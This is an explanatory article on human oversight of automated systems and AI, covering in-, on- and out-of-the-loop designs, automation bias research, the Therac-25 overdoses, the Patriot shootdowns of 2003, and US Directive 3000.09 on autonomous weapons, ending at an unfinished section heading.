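# Governing AI that controls robots or advises on decisions about life and liberty

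## The software, and the ways a person can be involved

Artificial intelligence (AI) software can affect people's lives and freedom by controlling a machine, such as a weapon, car or robot arm, or by advising judges, doctors, benefits officers, military commanders and others who have to make decisions about people. Governments, courts and standards bodies have written rules for both kinds of software, and these rules often call for a person to approve what it proposes, watch it, or answer for it afterwards. What that person can do depends on the software, how fast things happen, and why the rules call for a person, which lawmakers often don't state.

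### Software that moves things and software that advises

Controlling software is software whose output moves a physical machine without a person carrying out the action. For example, a robot arm lifts parts into a crate while a scanner monitors the floor around it. The software stops the arm when someone steps within a set distance and restarts it when the floor is clear, without anyone pressing a button. If the software is wrong, the arm will have moved before a person can correct the error.

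Advisory software produces a score, a label or a recommendation for a person to weigh before deciding. Some courts in the United States use such a tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the pretrial reform project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), describes nine factors used to predict whether a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again for any offence, or be arrested again for a violent one. The factors include earlier convictions and missed hearings, according to APPR's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021). The judge sees one score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for a new arrest, and a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. The PSA is an actuarial table, far simpler than a modern learning system, but a judge who uses it is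 in the same position as one advised by any other machine.

Judges typically have a lot of other information, including the strength of the evidence and the defendant's family ties, and they may hear from both sides and from victims. APPR insists that the judge always makes the final decision. A wrong score therefore does harm only if a judge acts on it.

The distinction is shaky at that last step. If the judge always follows the score, the score is in practice the decision, and the judge only signs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses this problem in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), using a borrowed term, "quasi-automation". Its example is the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk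 of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that they frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of quasi-automation, since people should often agree with an adviser that is often right. Better evidence would be how often officers departed from the tool when it was wrong. The EDPS still draws a sensible rule, which is that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is running by itself and supervise it accordingly.

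The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar result in law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that computes scores and passes them to banks. The banks formally made the lending decisions, but a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", in the court's words as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The judges saw a risk that companies could get round Article 22 by separating the scoring from the final decision. They held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank draws strongly on it. An identical score could therefore count as a decision with one lender and as advice with another, so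 examining the software alone isn't enough to classify it.

### One movement, three arrangements

Go back to the robot arm, and suppose that a worker reaches in to free a jammed part while the scanner is faulty. The software registers an empty floor. Its next command will swing the arm through the place where her hand is, half a metre away, at one metre a second. (The numbers are invented, but they make the differences easy to see.)

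With a human in the loop, the arm stays still until an operator approves the movement. The operator can prevent the injury and can take as long as he likes to decide. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe this person as a gate because the process produces nothing without the human contribution. This arrangement makes the work slow and tedious. An arm that makes ten movements a minute needs 4,800 approvals in an eight-hour shift, and the operator will probably pay less attention to the last of them than to the first.

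With a human on the loop, the arm moves by default while the operator watches with a stop button within reach. He has half a second, minus the arm's braking time, to notice the hand, understand the danger and react. Baum and Laux call this person a switch. They point to a well-known scale of automation on which one level has the computer act "if the human approves" and the next gives the human "a restricted time to veto". Although these levels are only one step apart on the scale, the operator's causal role is reversed. If he is looking elsewhere, the machine stands still at the first level but moves at the second.

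A designer can give the operator more time by slowing the robot arm or announcing each movement two seconds ahead. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether a person can step in before the output takes effect, however long or short the interval.

In the remaining arrangement, called "out of the loop" or "off the loop", no human is involved at run time. No supervisor can stop this particular swing of the arm. The engineers who chose the scanner, the speed limit and the stopping distance could have prevented the injury, and they had months to do so. Others can read the incident log afterwards and change the settings, which helps the next worker. Sometimes no other arrangement is possible. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of fuel injector pumps, which run too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers fix the limits beforehand. This works when engineers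 know the system and can specify what it may and may not do, but it stops working when the surroundings change in ways they did not foresee. Similarly, Baum and Laux note that nobody can correct a car's automatic emergency braking in the moment, but someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity in advance.

Usage of these terms varies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. This arrangement can handle large volumes of decisions but reveals harm to individuals late. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, follow 2019 EU guidelines in adding a "human in command", who holds ultimate authority over the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, use "in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular decision, including people whom others would place "on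 the loop", and deliberately do not require that the person do the job well. So when a company or ministry says its system has a human in the loop, that person may be an approver with time to think, a supervisor with half a second to intervene, or someone who routinely clicks "yes".

Advisory software usually leaves more time, though not always enough. A judge, for example, has the length of the hearing. The EDPS observes that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question, since checking that a photograph shows a person driving is quicker than judging whether it shows a traffic offence. A manager who allots the same few seconds to both is in effect accepting more missed errors on the second question.

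### Four reasons for wanting a person there

Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop might play. The less flattering ones include the "warm body", who is there to preserve a job, and the "stand-in", who is there so that somebody can say something was done. The public case for human involvement rests mostly on four reasons, and each requires a different person with different powers.

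The most obvious reason to involve a person is to catch the software's mistakes. The idea is that machines are better at repetitive work and people at unusual cases, so a combination gets the best of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after the phrases "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They regard the idea as intuitive but wrong, because handovers, poor displays and inadequate training cause errors that neither the person nor the machine would have made alone. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes the policy scholar Ben Green's remark that human oversight rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people are able to do it.

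The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, lists four things a person needs to catch errors: a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the output, real freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. Arguably, the person also needs an independent view of the facts. Baum and Laux describe a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay and could not judge them as well without it. The surgeon is indispensable to the operation but badly placed to notice errors in the overlay. Even a reviewer with her own sources may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available information shows that it is wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, mainly concerns catching errors, since its stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

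A person may also be involved to take responsibility. If software contributes to a death or a wrongful detention, someone should have to answer for it, and a machine cannot. Holding the person responsible is fair if they had the power, information and time to make the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a similar test, called tracing, which checks whether the system's behaviour can be traced back to a human who understood it and could influence it.

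The person nearest to a system is often blamed for failures they could not prevent. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain had put an error-prone navigation system into manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let crew members transfer the steering between stations without realising it. The display showed which station had control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. The researcher M. C. Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology, which they can do without having any power over it.

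People also want someone to judge the circumstances and hear the person affected. Software that predicts from past cases places a defendant in a group and reports what people in that group tended to do. *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) contrasts this with individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits without generalising from earlier ones. It argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. Crootof and colleagues give a medical example in which a program estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. A physician who has talked to her will know that the estimate, though fine for most patients, is useless for her.

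A hearing does little for a person if the official who listens has no say in the decision. An essay on Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, cites the rule from the US Supreme Court case *Morgan v. United States*: "the one who hears must be the one who decides." But the more freely officials adjust for circumstances, the less consistently they treat similar cases, and consistency is one of the better arguments for using a score.

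The fourth reason is a moral objection to machines making decisions about life or liberty at all. On this view, letting software make a significant decision about a person treats her as an object, reducing her to what the legal scholar Lee Bygrave calls a "data shadow". Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the argument, in which a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because he can listen, explain or change the result. Another scholar, Tal Zarsky, has called the strong form "neo-Luddite". The objection also covers only decisions that can offend someone's dignity, such as sentencing a defendant, and not an automated air defence's decision to intercept a missile.

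If the strong form of the objection is right, it would apply even to a sentencing program that predicted reoffending more accurately than any judge. Holding that view may therefore mean accepting more errors to keep the decision with a human. Someone who wants a person there only to catch errors should be willing to remove that person once the evidence shows that they add more mistakes than they prevent.

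In a release hearing, one reviewer can easily satisfy one demand and miss another. A judge who listens carefully to the defendant but adopts the score regardless has given him a hearing of sorts without catching any errors. An analyst who audits last year's scores may find an error that affected thousands of people without having met any of them. A clerk who explains the outcome needs to understand how the score was produced but doesn't need the power to change it. Combining these jobs in one person creates another problem. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must act for the process to run is part of that process and may lack the distance to oversee it. They suggest layers of oversight, with someone further removed looking for patterns across many decisions.

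### The instruments

Governments have seven main instruments for shaping these arrangements.

- Product approval means that a regulator examines a device or vehicle before anyone may sell it.
- Rules on use bind the organisation that runs the system, as French law does in barring automated decision-making from the courts.
- Individual rights allow the person affected to demand something, such as human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR.
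- Liability obliges someone to pay, or to face punishment, after the harm has happened.
- Procurement terms are conditions that a public body writes into the contract when it buys software.
- Technical standards are detailed specifications, usually the work of expert committees, on matters such as how a machine should stop.
- Treaties bind states to one another, and an old one can matter unexpectedly: the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic takes for granted that a vehicle has a driver.

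Regulation, competition and liability can each put a person into the loop or push one out without anyone planning it. Crootof and colleagues note that developers of software for physicians can avoid costly regulation by designing the product to keep a physician involved, which gives them a reason to do so whether or not the physician improves the result. In high-frequency trading, where no law requires a human, competition on speed drives people out. American judges tend to blame the person in the loop for an accident involving a robot, so a car manufacturer that knows this has an incentive to hand control back to the driver in a split-second emergency, when the driver is least able to use it.

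## 1948 to 2011: people supervising automatic machines

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed targets on long watches. He built a simulated radar display, the "Clock Test", and had volunteers watch it for two hours for a rare signal. His results, published in 1948, showed that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

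Supervising a machine that acts by itself is much the same job as the one Mackworth's volunteers did. With a 10 percent loss, a supervisor can still catch many faults but is a poor choice as the only protection against a rare, fatal one.

### The operator's leftover jobs

By the 1970s engineers were describing in some detail how people and computers might share control. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) studied how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does everything. Over the next three levels the computer offers options, narrows them down and then suggests one. Baum and Laux contrast the next two levels. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. In the wording that engineers usually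 quote, a computer at level 8 "informs the human only if asked", and one at level 10 ignores the human. The scale ranks how much authority the person keeps but doesn't measure whether they are able to use it.

Jobs near the middle of the scale were becoming more common. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described operators with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why such jobs go wrong. Her examples came mainly from process plants, such as chemical works and power stations, where operators were expected to take over in abnormal conditions.

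Bainbridge starts with the designer, who automates a plant because operators are slow and make mistakes. But designers also make mistakes, which get built into the machine. They automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks".

One of these is taking over when something breaks. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, making the output swing around the target. People lose this skill when they don't use it, so an operator who has spent years watching a reliable controller may be a novice again in an emergency. He will then find it hard to tell whether the swings come from the fault or from his own corrections. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30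 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor who must act at once has no time for that. Bainbridge concludes that the person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

The operator's other job is to watch the machine. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. A 10 percent loss does not support a claim that strong. Her other objection would apply even to a supervisor who never got tired. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so nobody can check it in real time. The supervisor can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear what standard the supervisor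 should use. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's job "an impossible task". The objection is weaker when the supervisor has information the computer never received, as a doctor who has talked to the patient often does.

Most of Bainbridge's remedies either reduce the supervisor's work or give him practice. Alarms should monitor the process, and a plant that is cheap to stop should stop automatically. Operators could run the process by hand for part of each shift or train on simulators, although no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. Automatic systems should also "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge says only a reliable automatic response will do. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, they shouldn't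 build the plant. She also says the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

The paper's argument draws on other people's studies and on anecdotes, some of which count against it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. This is an example of what Parasuraman and Riley later called the "disuse" of automation, as opposed to its "misuse", meaning overreliance. Bainbridge also observed that designers keep people in some high-risk systems because the public won't accept such systems without them, so an operator's presence there is no evidence that he makes the plant safer.

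### Measuring automation bias

Bainbridge had no measurement of how much worse people do when a machine shares their task. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computerised aid. The volunteers were 80 students in two groups, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the US space agency NASA, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

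Each student flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone. There were 100 of these events. Half the students also had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and other instruments were always right.

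The aid failed to report six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka defines an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a commission error as following the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unreported events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though a glance at the gauge or map would have shown that each was wrong. Only one student followed none of them.

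The aid still improved the total score, as the following table shows. Some of its entries come from subtracting Skitka's figures from one another.

| Events | Number | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid was right | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid was silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid was wrong | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses on ordinary events than students without it, and about six fewer on the events where the aid failed. According to the published paper's abstract, students without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true for the events where the aid failed but not for the total. Whether the aid is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a gauge reading is a nuisance but following a wrong instruction brings down the aircraft, about five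 more correct responses overall don't justify using it.

The students' oversight also added little to the total. The aid was right on 88 events, so a machine that always obeyed it would have scored 88. The students scored 88.7, even though they had accurate instruments in front of them and knew that the aid was fallible. They weren't especially trusting of the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81 percent of events when the true figure was 94 percent.

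Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction affected either kind of error. Students whose training explained the two errors and how to avoid them made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for students given ordinary training, but the training did not reduce omission errors.

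Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits made the same two kinds of error as the students at a desktop simulator. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and were less likely to make errors, but the researchers found this pattern only by searching the data afterwards. Some pilots remembered seeing warning signs that had never appeared, which is a problem for any inquiry that relies on an operator's account of why he agreed with a machine.

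### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents. Outsiders therefore know only part of how AECL developed the software.

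The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a beam with roughly 100 times the current struck a target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out and weakened the resulting rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received a concentrated and possibly fatal dose.

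Separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this on the earlier Therac-20. Mechanical interlocks physically stop a machine from operating unless some condition holds, such as the turntable being in position. AECL left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software, which one programmer had written over several years. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. The analysts put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without justifying the figure.

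Operators sat at a terminal outside the shielded treatment room. The terminal showed some faults only as the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. If the machine merely paused, the operator could press the P key, for "proceed", up to five times before a full reset. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. One operator testified that she had heard about "so many safety mechanisms" in training that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

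In March 1986 the operator of a radiation therapy machine was treating a man at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. She typed "x" for X-rays by habit, noticed that the prescription called for electrons, moved the cursor up and corrected the entry. Leveson and Turner explain that one part of the program had already read the first entry and did not check for changes during the roughly eight seconds it took to set up the beam for X-rays. Another part read the corrected entry and set the turntable for electrons, and no code compared the two settings.

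The screen showed "beam ready", so she turned the beam on. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered 6 units of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the beam hit him again. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she found out only when he pounded on the door. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical single treatment. He died five months later. In April the same operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

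The cryptic messages had taught operators to press P without thinking. That habit probably explains the second burst of radiation, but it can't explain the first, which came when everything on the screen looked normal. Even afterwards the display wrongly showed a low dose, because the beam had overwhelmed the dose sensors. Leveson and Turner call the user interface "a side issue" and argue that nobody can expect operators to verify software without some means of detecting its errors.

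People did find the fault once they had time. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce Malfunction 54 after the March accident and said an overdose was impossible. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. Eventually they could trigger the malfunction at will by entering the correction fast enough. Bainbridge had written that people can be "impressive problem solvers" when they aren't rushed.

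The Therac-20 had the same programming error that killed two people in Texas, but its independent circuits kept the beam off. At the University of Chicago, the error only blew fuses. This happened whenever a new class of students began using the machine, and a physicist there found that they were triggering the error by editing the screen in unusual ways.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and display the results as icons, and the system identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals with them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery.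 The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and published a summary of its classified report.

The board found that Patriot had classified the two aircraft as attacking missiles. It described a complex chain of failures in each incident and often lacked the data to establish exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The electronic identification system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Links between air defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone", with little outside information to compare with its own screen. Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators "to trust the system's software".

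That training made sense for the war the designers had in mind, in which many missiles would arrive at once and hesitation would be fatal. In Iraq, Patriot units engaged ballistic missiles nine times in 30 days, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could be expected to produce a few fatal mistakes.

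The operators had also lost practice, much as Bainbridge had predicted. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had trained for 12 years mainly to defend against ballistic missiles. It said that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air "have atrophied".

The operators may have been less credulous than "trust" suggests. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a Patriot battery, described operators wondering whether the targets on their screens were real, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). Some of the supposed missiles did not exist, and others were American aircraft, but the operators had few ways to check. A public database of AI incidents, which holds a copy of the article, lists the Navy pilot as killed "upon approval to fire".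 A database heading is thin evidence, but if it is right, a person approved that launch and the approval step did not save the pilot.

SpaceNews summarised the findings as showing that Patriot had "too much autonomy". The board itself recommended more operator involvement and control, along with new software, displays and training. Those additions matter because an operator with a veto but no independent information would still have had to guess. The board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But in a heavier attack, waiting for human approval could mean intercepting fewer missiles.

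### Interlocks, reporting and functional safety

Canadian regulators had asked for changes to the Therac-25 before anyone died in Texas. In November 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, they told AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment instead of pausing it, and to install an independent check on the turntable. AECL cut the permitted retries from five to three but did not install the check.

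The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in February 1987, after another overdose that it attributed to a different software fault. It asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine treatments until the company made corrections, including a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single dangerous pulse. An FDA official, quoted by Leveson and Turner, said he couldn't be certain all the software errors were gone, but was confident that the new safety features would prevent a catastrophe. With this approach, safety depends much less on the programmer and hardly at all on the operator.

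In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report accidents with medical devices to the manufacturer and the FDA. Hospitals previously had no duty to report them, and government auditors estimated that the FDA heard of fewer than 1 percent of the deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving devices in hospitals. J. A. Rawlinson, a Canadian medical physicist, wanted to go further and have an independent panel analyse the safety of each new type of accelerator before any hospital used it.

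Engineers in many industries adopted a more general version of these ideas, called functional safety. The main international standard, IEC 61508, dates from the late 1990s, and the International Electrotechnical Commission revised it in 2010. Engineers first identify what could go wrong and define a safety function to prevent it, such as "no beam unless the turntable is in position". They then assign the function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, according to how much it must reduce the risk. For a function that operates only occasionally, level 1 permits it to fail between one in ten and one in 100 of the times it is needed, and level 4 between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Software doesn't wear out at a predictable rate, so the standard specifies how to develop and test it. Someone independent of the project must assess the result. Factories used similar reasoning when they fenced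 off industrial robots and made them stop if someone opened the gate.

Leveson and Turner warn that a company may think its responsibility ends once it meets a standard. Hardware protection can also disappear gradually. Three decades after the accidents, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that where engineers still used hardware backups, software often controlled them.

An interlock also needs a condition that engineers can define and a sensor can detect. A switch can detect the position of a turntable but not whether an aircraft is hostile. The nearest equivalent in the Defense Science Board's recommendations was a set of safe corridors for returning aircraft. Outside those corridors, a Patriot crew would still have to decide what the icon on the screen represented.

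## 2012 to 2023: the first rules on autonomous weapons

By 2012 several weapons, including the Patriot missile system, could already fire without waiting for an operator's approval. That November the United States published the first national policy on such weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. A revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. Both versions apply to the department and the armed forces but not to other agencies, such as the Central Intelligence Agency.

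### What the directive requires

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the software is. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, but the directive then calls it operator-supervised. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

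If an operator picks out one enemy air defence radar and fires a missile that steers itself there, the missile is semi-autonomous, even if nobody can call it back. An armed drone sent to search a strip of coast for two hours and attack anything that emits a certain radar signal is autonomous. Under the 2012 text, someone might have argued that the drone was only semi-autonomous, because the operator had selected "all radars of this type" as a target group. The 2023 text rules this out by defining a specific target group as, for example, one particular formation of tanks rather than a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, calls this the most significant clarification in the new version.

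The design of all these weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither version says what level is appropriate. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for UN talks, explains that "appropriate" is flexible on purpose, because the right level differs between weapons, situations and even functions of one weapon. The judgment can also come well before the attack. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

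The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the department's AI principles call for a way to deactivate systems that misbehave. But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon also covers one that nobody supervises after launch, so the text is looser than the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) suggests. That article reads the standard as meaning that people must keep the ability to override the weapon.

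Much of the directive aims to make weapons do what their commanders intended. Testers must try them in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. They must also check that the safety features still work after software changes. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time the commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. The drone in the example would have to stop after two hours and stay over its strip of coast.

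The 2012 version said these measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version says they will provide "sufficient confidence". The 2023 version also says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels". The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee that a weapon is free of errors, but it leaves the department to decide how many are acceptable.

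Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, the design, training, testing and the weapon's legality. The following table applies the 2023 rules to some invented cases.

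| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile homes in on a radar that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | No |
| Automatic jammer disrupts enemy radars without destroying them | Autonomous | No |
| Drone hunts for any radar of one type, and an operator can call it off | Operator-supervised | Yes |
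| The same drone with nobody supervising it | Autonomous | Yes |
| Gun guarding a base fires at people, and an operator can stop it | Operator-supervised | Yes |

The exemption for defensive weapons has grown. In 2012 it covered supervised weapons that protected bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version also exempts weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or protect a base from some distance away. Scharre points out that the old rule kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

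The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Any one of the three reviewing officials can now request a waiver, whereas the 2012 rules required all three to request it together. The 2012 rules also did not allow a waiver to remove the legal review. The new waiver clause has no such exception, but another paragraph requires a legal review whenever the department buys or modifies such a weapon.

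It is hard to know how strict the senior review is. A department spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). In 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress has since demanded annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and in 2026 a House committee approved a draft bill that would require the Pentagon to update the directive again, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

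### A ban, or meaningful human control

Two days before the directive came out, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*. It called on governments to ban the development, production and use of "fully autonomous weapons" before anyone built them. According to Harvard Law School's summary, the report's two main concerns were that machines would lack the human qualities that act as a check on killing civilians, and that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for the harm the machines did.

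According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), the proposed ban would cover even weapons under some human supervision, if that supervision is so limited that humans are effectively out of the loop. It would not cover automatic defences such as Israel's Iron Dome, which carry out a fixed sequence of actions against incoming rockets.

The same review welcomed Directive 3000.09 as "in effect a moratorium" with possible waivers. This misreads the directive, which contains no prohibition to waive. A weapon outside the exemptions may go ahead once it has the additional signatures required. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) still corrects news reports that American policy prohibits such weapons.

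Article 36, a British campaign group, also wanted a ban but based it on a positive duty. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) argued that international law should require "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. A later briefing (Article 36, 2015) explained that "meaningful" control had to involve more than someone pressing a button in response to a computer's signal.

In 2018 the United States used almost the same example to argue against the idea of control. It said that an operator who approves every strike by reflex controls the weapon but exercises little if any judgment, and that automation can improve judgment by giving the operator time to understand the wider situation. Both sides therefore considered reflexive approval inadequate, but they disagreed about when a person has to think. On the American view, a well-informed decision to launch the drone could be enough. Article 36 asks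 for control over each attack, so what it requires depends heavily on whether the drone's whole flight counts as one attack or each radar it hits counts as a separate one.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and possible effects, and who recognises their own moral responsibility for them. Neither condition requires anyone to approve an attack.

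Suppose an enemy crew has parked its radar beside a hospital. The commander wants to destroy radars but has a strong reason not to hit the hospital. A drone that detects only radar signals will attack anyway, so it fails the tracking condition. It might meet the condition over a fenced airfield with no civilians nearby, where the signal carries nearly all the information that matters to the commander.

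Suppose that the drone sometimes mistakes the radar on a fishing boat for a military one. Its engineers know about this fault but don't know where the army will use the drone. The commander knows that the coast is full of fishing boats but doesn't know about the fault. Neither the engineers nor the commander understands what the drone is likely to do there, so the drone fails the tracing condition as well. Having an operator approve each strike from a screen showing only "radar detected" would not solve either problem.

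The conditions help identify what has gone wrong, but they don't set a threshold. No weapon responds to every reason a commander might have, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't say how many it may ignore. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think it is more urgent to decide which powers over a weapon only people may hold, particularly in the last interaction before it uses force. Such a rule is easier to check, but the person holding those powers may still know too little to use them well.

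### Arguments for and against

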